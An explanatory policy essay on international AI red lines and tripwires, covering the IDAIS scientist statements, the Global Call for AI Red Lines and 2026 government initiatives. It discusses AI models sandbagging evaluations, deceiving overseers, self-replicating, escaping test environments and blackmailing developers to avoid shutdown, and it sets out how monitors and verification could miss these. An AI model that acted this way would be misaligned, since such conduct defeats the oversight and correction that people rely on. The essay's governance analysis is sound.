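# International AI red lines as tripwires that need no advance warning

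## Red lines, tripwires and the problem of warning

An international AI red line is a limit, agreed in advance between states, on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do, what it may be able to do, or what people may do with it. Examples would be a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval. Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines at a meeting in Beijing in 2024. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that civil-society groups launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on a set by the end of 2026.

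Red lines are attractive partly because they might work without a forecast. Governments usually try to find out what a rival is about to do, with mixed success. With a red line, states specify an event and can respond to it whether or not anyone predicted it, provided they have settled what they will do. This would be a considerable advantage with AI, because there are good reasons to expect predictions to fail.

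### Why warning may fail

For AI, the relevant sense of strategic warning is intelligence that a rival is about to gain a dangerous capability or to act. Not all intelligence professionals use the term this way. In *Strategic Warning: If Surprise is Inevitable, What Role for Analysis?*, Jack Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, used it for broad changes in the level of danger and classed notice of a particular attack or weapons breakthrough as tactical warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) come closer to the sense needed for AI in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper that calls for strategic warning of technologies that may be about to emerge.

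An older article, the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, describes a narrower idea that long shaped American thinking, in which warning means a judgment that an attack is imminent. This idea rested on the presumption that evidence builds up as an enemy makes last-minute preparations, so analysts can give their firmest warning in the final hours or days. Troops and ships do tend to leave such evidence, but an AI laboratory leaves much less.

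Hardware is the visible part of AI development. Developers train frontier models, the most advanced AI models at a given time, on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce an AI agreement, lists distinctive buildings and heavy power consumption among the signs of such sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone monitoring the grid. Yet according to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them.

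An intelligence agency could presumably do better than a research group with public sources, but detection is getting harder. The work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continues, doing the work of the 130-megawatt cluster will take about 32 megawatts three years later, and hundreds of sites in the world are that size. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as a difficulty for inspectors looking for undeclared ones.

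Hardware shows how much a rival can compute, but little about how well the rival uses that capacity. An improvement in training methods may consist of code changes that only a small team knows about, with no new buildings and no large increase in electricity use. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much as chips, and that a state which counts chips could miss them. Its main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

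How much the example proves is open to dispute. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, since academic papers, patents and commercial activity had shown what Chinese developers were doing. In their account, officials did not talk often enough to the people who could read these signs. A government can fix that, but the fix depends on the rival working in the open, as DeepSeek largely did. A laboratory under orders to keep quiet would publish nothing, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns against taking comfort from silence, because other countries would try to keep secret any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage.

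Outsiders may have little evidence to warn them of an advance, even when the developer is a private company in an open society. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic published a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and its overall gains exceeded the earlier trend. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify, but it would not describe the advance because the details were "research-sensitive", according to a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. A foreign agency looking for a cyberweapons programme would not have found one either, because Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill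 came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

The public also learned of the model late. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February, 42 days before the system card appeared on 7 April. Making a system available only to the organisation that developed it is called internal deployment (Apollo Research, 2025), and it is normal practice. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe companies using their most advanced models for weeks or months before a possible release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objects in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) to laboratories that develop models in secret and announce them only on release. Laws in California and New York, and a code of practice in the European Union, now call for reports on the risks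 of internal use. These reports help the regulators who receive them, but a military laboratory in a rival state will not send them one.

Estimates of a rival's progress have been both too high and too low, and a government that does not know which way its own estimate is wrong cannot correct it by simply assuming the worst. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven them to build the atomic bomb with too little caution. The same paper cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI. But the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than American intelligence had estimated, and in June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had approached the American frontier faster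 than intelligence agencies anticipated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models that it keeps private.

Errors in such estimates carry over into any policy based on them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The AI Frontiers essay on that plan warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) and attack. The United States might also overlook a powerful new model design and do nothing.

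### What a tripwire needs

Davis, writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought that intelligence services could reduce surprise but never abolish it, so he wanted them to aim to limit damage instead of treating the avoidance of surprise as the standard. On his reading of the public record, analysts had given strategic warning before the attacks and officials had believed it, but protective measures did not follow. He also cites intelligence scholars who hold that a government with good preparations and no warning will limit damage better than one with a warning and no preparations. He draws a comparison with a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but still fits lights, locks and an alarm.

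A tripwire is a preparation of this kind. It is a defined event that sets off a response decided beforehand.

A smoke alarm is a household example of a tripwire. Nobody has to predict a fire to install one. The manufacturer has set how much smoke will trigger it, and the family has ideally agreed what to do when it sounds. But it still needs a working sensor and someone to respond. It is useless if the battery is dead, if it is in the hall and the fire is in the garage, or if nobody is home to hear it. If it goes off every time someone makes toast, somebody will eventually take the battery out. And it saves people only if the fire leaves them time to get out.

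A red line sets a prohibition but does not settle what happens when somebody breaks it. Some AI companies have written both the line and the response into their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the capability thresholds in these rules, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks, and the conditions for halting plans to deploy such a model. To detect whether a model has reached a threshold, the policies rely on capability evaluations, which test whether it can carry out a specified dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network.

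Whether a tripwire frees a state from having to know about its rival depends on whether "knowing" means foreknowledge or detection. Foreknowledge is knowing, before anyone crosses a line, who will cross it and roughly when. Detection is learning that someone is crossing the line or has crossed it. The Cuban missile crisis shows the difference. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba, an estimate that Davis uses to illustrate the hazards of prediction. Washington had warned Moscow against doing so. The estimate was wrong, but in October reconnaissance aircraft photographed the missile sites, and President Kennedy could act on the photographs. He then spent days with his advisers working out what to do, which shows that the warning to Moscow was a red line and not a tripwire.

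A policy is warning-independent if an event can trigger it even when no one foresaw the event. Such a policy may still depend on detecting the event. A smoke alarm, for example, needs no advance warning of a fire, but it does have to detect smoke.

### Capabilities, behaviours and uses

Which sensor would work for an AI red line depends on what the line limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divides red lines into those on uses and those on behaviours, and so does *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. This division obscures a third kind, red lines on capabilities. The Global Call explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", and one of its examples would prohibit systems "capable of replicating" themselves without explicit human authorisation. Detecting that a system can replicate itself takes different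 instruments from detecting that it has done so.

A capability red line limits what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it, while a behaviour red line limits what it actually does. Autonomous replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself without human approval or help, illustrates the difference. A capability red line would rule out a model that managed to copy itself to another machine when testers set it the task, so an evaluation can reveal the crossing before any harm occurs. The same model would cross a behaviour red line only if it copied itself without approval outside a test, and someone would have to notice, perhaps from computer logs or from a copy running where none should be.

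A use red line limits what people may do with an AI system, however capable or well-behaved the system is. Handing an AI system the decision to launch nuclear weapons would cross one. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that this decision should stay with humans. No test of a model can show whether a government is keeping to that agreement, because the evidence is in the government's orders and command arrangements.

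Red lines on capabilities trip early, but they also trip for models that would never have misbehaved, which makes them burdensome to obey and gives developers a reason to dispute them. A line on behaviour avoids this problem because it trips only after a system has done something prohibited. If the system can copy itself, however, even the first violation may be hard to undo. To address this, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would require developers to prove before deployment that their systems will not cross a behaviour line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. The essay concedes that developers probably cannot do this for many current language models. Unless regulators keep those models off the market until developers can, a behaviour line will have to work as an alarm that goes off after a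 model has crossed it.

Any red line must also be precise enough to test. The same essay gives "power-seeking" as a hard case, because it is unclear whether the term covers a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a user's task. Self-replication is easier to define because it consists of identifiable actions with identifiable results. However, the essay's definition covers a system "copying or improving itself", and copying and improving are better treated separately. A copy is no more capable than its original, whereas in recursive self-improvement AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. This could put a laboratory far ahead of its rivals. It is also harder to name the event that should trigger the response, because ordinary research gradually becomes recursive self-improvement as AI systems take over more of the work.

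### At home and next door

A government that monitors only its own AI developers will not detect a rival crossing a red line until the effects reach it. At home, it has legal power over developers and can monitor them wherever it chooses. It can order evaluations before a company uses a model internally, demand reports and halt a project. It needs no information about a rival to do this, but it does need the will to keep enforcing its red lines when officials suspect that the rival has not stopped. The regrets of the Manhattan Project scientists suggest how strongly such a suspicion can influence people, even when it is mistaken.

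Detecting that a rival has crossed a red line would require a sensor in a building the rival controls. A model might cross a capability line during an evaluation that only a handful of employees witness, all of whom have reason to keep quiet. Verification procedures, which the parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance, are meant to overcome this problem, but a state with something to hide will resist them.

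A red line that needs no advance warning therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it can bind a state's own developers when the state knows nothing reliable about its rival. The second is whether it can bind the rival, given that the state would no longer have to forecast a crossing but would still have to detect one inside the rival's laboratory.

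## The scientists' red lines: Beijing 2024 and the dialogues around it

Only states can agree on an international red line, but scientists have done much of the early drafting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists began this series of meetings in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. Each ended with a joint statement. The signatories are individuals, so the statements bind no government, but they show what wording both Chinese and Western experts were willing to sign.

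### A response without lines, then lines without a response

In Oxford the scientists agreed on how to respond to a crossed red line before they had any lines. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley, contains their statement and its nineteen signatories. The statement recommends "clear red lines" whose crossing would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy, and calls on governments to cooperate in preserving the ability to do this. It does not list the lines. It also calls on governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies and derivatives, because once anyone can download a model, governments cannot ensure that every copy is shut down unless they know who has one.

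Five months later, in Beijing, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five red lines, on replication or improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The scientists no longer included the shutdown order. The closest they came was to hope that governments would have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

The twenty-four people who signed in Beijing included Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio and Yao has won the Turing Award; the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying; Zhang Peng of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; and Li Hang of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists nobody from a leading American laboratory. The newsletter AI Safety in China pointed out that the statement contains no binding requirements,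 so Zhipu AI and ByteDance had not committed to any concrete measure.

The group presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Ya-Qin Zhang later credited the dialogues with supplying material for the policies of many governments, including China's, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), but he is not a neutral judge because he helped found the series.

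### What would count as a crossing

Most of the red lines in the Beijing statement limit either an AI system's capabilities or its behaviour, and the verbs show which. The lines on self-replication and self-improvement without human approval, damaging cyberattacks and deceiving overseers limit capability, because they cover what a system should not "be able to" do. The line on power seeking limits behaviour, because it covers how a system should not "take actions". The weapons line does not fit neatly into either group, because it concerns how a system affects other people's abilities.

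A system crosses the line if it can autonomously carry out a cyberattack that results in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Suppose a model being tested on a mock company network gets from an office laptop to the payment system without help. The test causes no financial loss, so the testers have to estimate what the same attack would cost a real company. The statement sets no threshold for a serious loss, and a loss that would ruin a small firm might be minor for a bank. It is also unclear whether an attack is still autonomous when a person has chosen the target.

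These gaps began to matter within two years. The London declaration of April 2026 describes frontier systems that can find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and browser" (reproduced in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). That capability sounds close to the Beijing line, if not past it. Yet the signatories did not declare that anyone had crossed the line. They had no procedure for doing so, and when readers must each judge whether a red line has been crossed, they will argue about that before anyone responds.

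The weapons line has the same problem with "substantially". Under it, no AI system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers measure this effect, called uplift, by giving one group of people the model and another only the internet, then comparing how well they do. The London signatories wrote that controlled studies had found "substantial virology uplift" in drafting laboratory protocols. Drafting a protocol falls far short of designing a weapon, so they were not admitting that a model had crossed the line. But nobody can show that none has, because the Beijing statement does not specify how much help is substantial, or whether to measure it on amateurs or trained virologists. The line also bars AI systems from violating the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties bind states, so the Beijing signatories presumably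 meant that a system must not help anyone do what the treaties prohibit.

The Beijing wording does little to settle what counts as power seeking. No system should "unduly" increase its power and influence, which implies that some increase is acceptable, but the statement doesn't specify how much. One fix would be to define undue power as access beyond what people have granted. If a company gives an AI agent access to a calendar and the agent grants itself administrator rights to the whole network, the change will be visible in the logs, and nobody has to debate the agent's motives. But this rule would not cover power that people hand over freely, so an AI system could run half a country's ministries without breaking it if the ministers had asked it to.

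### The human-approval exception

Under the red line on replication and improvement, a system must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies.

Some exception was unavoidable, because companies run many copies of a model at once and engineers use AI tools to build the next model. A flat ban would have outlawed some signatories' ordinary work. The signatories were worried about a system slipping out of human control. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, described this danger at a conference in Shanghai that July. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports his warning that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

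A government worried about a rival fears a different danger. The rival's best laboratory could set its AI systems to work on designing their successors, with engineers assisting and a committee explicitly approving each new generation. The laboratory could pull years ahead this way without going near the red line. The exception therefore permits recursive self-improvement carried out on orders, which is the programme a rival would fear most.

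The statement also doesn't say whose approval counts. If an engineer's approval is enough, a foreign agency that learned of a copy running on an unfamiliar server could not tell whether it was a violation. Only the laboratory's own records would show whether the copy had been approved, and the laboratory could write those records afterwards.

It is also odd for a limit on ability to depend on permission. A model that can copy itself when an engineer asks it to can presumably do so when nobody has asked. If the red line limits ability, approval is irrelevant, and any model that copies itself unaided in a test has crossed it. But the signatories may have meant the line to cover the model together with its safeguards, so that a model may have the ability as long as the safeguards prevent it from copying itself without a person's approval. That reading is more lenient to developers, but the same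 model could then comply in one data centre and cross the line in another, so an inspector would have to examine the data centre as well as the model.

### Why the deception line protects the others

The deception line is narrower than its name suggests. It rules out only systems that can "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross one of the other four lines.

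The other four red lines depend on the one against deception because much of the evidence about them comes from giving a model tasks and watching what it does. A model that recognises a test might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers would then record that it cannot copy itself or break into a network, and no one would be alerted.

The red line against consistently deceiving testers is hard to enforce. A model that can do this will probably also hide that it can, so testers will mostly catch models that deceive badly. They can look for indirect signs, such as differences between a model's test results and its later behavior in use. They can also train a model to hide a skill and check whether their methods uncover it. Neither approach gives certainty, and "consistently" doesn't specify how often a deception must succeed before testers should act.

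The deception line also poorly suits a state watching a rival, because it covers deception by AI systems but not by people. A laboratory that tests its model honestly and then lies to foreign inspectors about the results has not crossed it.

### Registration, markets and the burden of proof

The Beijing signatories knew their lines were not ready for use. They wanted researchers to work out how to apply and test them before there was "a meaningful risk" of a line being crossed. Meeting that deadline still requires a forecast, because somebody has to predict when the risk will become meaningful to know how long the work can take.

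Their enforcement plan starts with domestic registration. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Computing power is the more practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but has to test the model to learn what it can do. The duty to register would then apply regardless of what anyone expected of the model. However, the statement gives no figure for the threshold, and each government's register would cover only the AI inside its own borders.

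The signatories proposed using trade to put pressure on other states. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met global standards. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed the statement, compared global rules on the worst AI risks with those on civil aviation safety in an interview that month, summarised by AI Safety in China. The comparison shows the appeal of the idea, because countries can refuse landing to a foreign airline if they distrust the authority that oversees it. But a military laboratory doesn't need that kind of access, and its government could pass the audit by regulating every company strictly while leaving the army out. It is also hard to picture the rest of the world closing its markets to the United States or China.

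The boldest proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The Oxford signatories had already wanted developers to satisfy regulators before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. Russell said then that developers who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their systems."

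Putting the burden of proof on developers changes what a regulator has to detect. With an ordinary tripwire, work continues if the sensor fails, but under this rule work stops unless developers can show that it is safe, so the regulator does not have to catch violations as they happen. Within a state's own borders, this removes the need for a forecast and much of the need for detection. The government would still have to find anyone who trained a large model without seeking approval, and it would still not know whether a rival's regulator was equally strict.

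The weak point of the Beijing standard is the proof it requires, because a test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting six months later, concedes that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, which is not enough to guarantee safety. A regulator who held developers to the Beijing standard would therefore come under great pressure to accept something weaker.

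### What Venice added

The Venice meeting concentrated on enforcing the Beijing red lines and introduced the term "tripwires" to the dialogues. Under the proposal, each country's AI safety authority would commit to model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans, and an international body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures. The signatories also said states should agree on their preparations for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale", which is in effect a request for a policy that doesn't depend on advance warning. Unfortunately, they did not define the tripwires, naming neither an event that would trigger them nor the response that would follow.

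They did describe something that works like a tripwire, which they called an early-warning threshold. It is a level of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Models below the threshold need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it must submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis meant to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or deployment. A test result above the threshold would then stop work until the experts agreed, even if nobody had foreseen that result, but it would concern only the developer's own model.

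Requiring independent experts to agree before training continues would also partly fix the human-approval exception, because a laboratory could no longer approve its own programme of self-improvement or invent the approval later. It is less clear how independent the experts would be inside a secret state project.

The Venice signatories did not set the levels, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director Zhou Bowen had proposed yellow warning lines alongside red ones in 2024, has since tried to. Concordia AI reports that it and the laboratory published a framework in July 2025 with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception, and that an accompanying report assessed 18 advanced models against them.

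For models already in use, the Venice statement suggests automated checks that would safely shut down a model operating outside its intended environment. This is the most literal tripwire in any of these texts, because no committee would have to meet before the shutdown. Incident reporting helps only after something has gone wrong. In October 2026, after models had escaped badly secured tests and compromised outside systems, about 400 scientists were still asking for an international registry of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

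The signatories of the Venice plan wanted research into verification so that states could first check AI developers' test results. The same methods might "in the future" let rival states check one another's claims, including their declarations of large training runs.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai signatories of July 2025 included verification in their description of the red lines. They called for "global verifiable behavioral red lines", in the words of Concordia AI, whose chief executive was a signatory. IDAIS's summary describes limits on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

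"Behavioral" marks a change from Beijing, where most of the lines limited what a system was able to do. One reason may be that some capabilities already existed. The Shanghai statement describes current systems with the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", which comes close to what the deception line was supposed to rule out. But limits on behaviour are harder for another state to verify. An inspector with a copy of a model can test its capabilities in an afternoon. To confirm that the model never does something, the inspector would have to watch every copy for as long as it runs.

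The London declaration does not use the term "red lines", but it contains the clearest trigger of the five. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for cyber capability, and any model that reached one would have to be tested before deployment and, where warranted, have its release delayed. A legal compact would require this, so it would not depend on voluntary promises alone. The delay, which need not be permanent, gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and cannot take it back.

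The change of target makes this easier to agree on. The threat in the declaration comes from criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who get hold of a powerful model, so the United States and China can treat it as a common problem. Each can begin by testing the models made on its own territory. But the trigger is tied to release, so it does not constrain a laboratory that builds a cyberweapon for its own government and never releases it.

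### Building a tripwire from the parts

A state could assemble a working tripwire for replication from these statements. Testers would ask a model to copy itself to another machine and run the copy. If it managed most of the steps, it would cross the early-warning threshold from Venice, and training would stop until outside experts approved the safety case. If an unapproved copy later turned up outside the laboratory, the Oxford rule would require shutting down every copy. States would still need to agree on the test, the experts and whose approval counts, but nobody would have to predict which laboratory would reach the threshold first. The cyberattack and weapons lines could become tripwires in the same way, with a standard test network in place of "serious" and an agreed uplift trial in place of "substantially".

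Power seeking is poorly suited to this because, beyond breaches of permission, there is no agreed event to test for. Self-improvement under human direction is also poorly suited because the Beijing text allows it. On these two points the signatories stated a principle, that people should stay in charge of AI. A government can act on such a principle at home by refusing permission to developers who cannot satisfy it, but it would find it much harder to use one to show that a rival had broken an agreement.

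## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and what governments have agreed

The scientists at the dialogues could only recommend red lines. In 2025, a group of civil-society organisations called on governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September. According to the call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre. They wanted the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the same deadline.

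### A demand that leaves the lines open

More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at its launch, and by the end of July 2026 it had more than 300 individual signatories and 90 organisations. Several of the scientists from the dialogues signed, including Bengio, Hinton and Yao. So did the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation, which no leading American developer has done.

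The organisers drew this wide support partly by not endorsing any specific red lines. They give examples but leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. A children's charity and an arms-control expert can therefore both sign without agreeing on what counts as a dangerous cyberattack. The drawback is that a government can also support the idea of red lines without accepting any specific one.

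The 2026 deadline for governments to agree on red lines depends on a forecast, although a red line might work without one. To explain why 2026 matters, the organisers cite expert predictions, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

### Ten examples

Six of the campaign's ten examples concern how AI is used. They would prohibit giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. They would also prohibit systems that pose as human, generate child sexual abuse material, or manipulate large populations more persuasively than human experts can.

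These uses differ greatly in how easily an outsider could detect them. Anyone who talks to a chatbot that claims to be human can report it, and a journalist can repeat the test. Nobody outside a nuclear command can test whether an AI system has launch authority. The persuasion example requires evidence that the system outperforms human experts and that it is being used against large populations. A controlled trial could settle the first point, but the second would require investigating whoever was running the campaign.

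The other four examples are listed as behaviours, though they mostly restrict which systems developers may build or release. One repeats the Beijing red line on replication and self-improvement, and another would prohibit deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

The example on cyberattacks is more detailed than its Beijing counterpart. It would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, with three minimum cases. The first is mass deception that lets novices steal login details at scale, and the second is a fully autonomous attack on well-defended infrastructure. Testers could try both on a mock network or with volunteers. The third is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Testing a model cannot show whether it has crossed this third line, because that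 also depends on how quickly software companies fix their products. The same model could be over the line in January and back within it by June because the companies had sped up.

The last example, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing any system that can't be shut down immediately if people lose control of it. A company could test whether it complies by running a drill in which it shuts down every copy and times the process. However, it could not run the drill on copies that other people have downloaded. Read literally, the principle would prohibit publishing the weights of any powerful model, which would be a problem for Z.ai because it has released models this way.

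The organisers also held six workshops in five countries, with diplomats from more than twenty countries taking part in the campaign's wider work. They report that the same six areas came up independently at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

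This is some evidence that governments could agree on an agenda, but it is limited because the campaign convened all the workshops and people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to have similar concerns. Agreeing that cyberattacks belong on the list is also much easier than agreeing on the test result that should stop a model's release.

### Three pillars and a missing response

The campaign wants any treaty to rest on three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, verification methods that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee the treaty. Creating that body does not determine what happens after it finds a violation.

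The organisers propose that national governments do most of the enforcement. Each would write the treaty into its own law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties on violators within its jurisdiction. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could check that companies and countries were complying.

If an American company trained a model that could replicate itself without authorisation, the United States could fine the company or withdraw its licence without needing a forecast. If the violator were a secret government laboratory, that government would have to punish itself. The international body might expose the violation, but the plan does not specify how the other parties would respond. A treaty on these three pillars could therefore set red lines for both companies and states but work as a tripwire only for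 companies.

### The United Nations takes up the subject

The organisers hoped to make progress through the United Nations during 2026. They suggested that the UN's new scientific panel on AI publish a brief on red lines that states could verify. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, could then have included a set of red lines in its outcome document.

The Geneva meeting did widen participation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI. The scientific panel has also begun to publish. One of its thematic papers stresses the value of testing models in local languages, since they perform much worse in some African languages and Caribbean creoles. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because a model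 that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. However, this advice on testing is still far from a list of prohibitions.

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that everyone acknowledged the need for governance, then asked "where is the action?" He wanted the countries that develop AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on international red lines. According to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), his examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

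Both of Türk's examples are things a system does, so they would be behaviour lines. They are also unusually concrete. A company can tell from its logs that a model has left its test environment, but it could not identify "power seeking" that way. But models had already done both, at least in tests. One of OpenAI's models had escaped its test environment in July, and Stanciuc notes that several laboratories had published evaluations in which models resorted to blackmail. If Türk's examples became red lines, governments would first have to decide what to do about existing systems.

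For detection, Türk called for independent verification alongside common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). His phrase "too powerful" implies that somebody should hold such a system back, but it doesn't specify whether to shut it down, keep it off the market or stop work on its successor.

Two weeks later, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in New York, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

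### A threshold that summons a meeting

A short text from 21 September is the closest any group of governments has come to a tripwire. Finland and Norway led it, and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text.

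The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

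This last request is structured like a tripwire. States would meet when a test shows that a model has reached an agreed level of ability, whether or not anyone expected the result. The signatories name no thresholds, so the institution would presumably have to set them. If it did, nobody would need to predict which company would cross one, or when.

A meeting is a modest response, but it would include states that host no AI developer and might otherwise be left out of the discussion. A government may also accept a duty to meet more readily than a duty to shut down its best laboratory. The participants would still have to decide what to do, as Kennedy's advisers did in 1962, and a few weeks of diplomacy could be too long if the model is already in use. States could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that the developer must stop work until the meeting ends.

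Testing before deployment also misses models that a laboratory keeps for its own use. This gap matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory can use one model to help build the next without selling either. The Call for Control does not mention that danger. Three days after its publication, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect in a statement on recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect had hosted a presentation of the Global Call at UN headquarters a year earlier.

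### Auditors and off switches without limits

Two other agreements in the autumn of 2026 concentrated on supervising companies and said little about what their models must not do.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", the term his administration now uses for all AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

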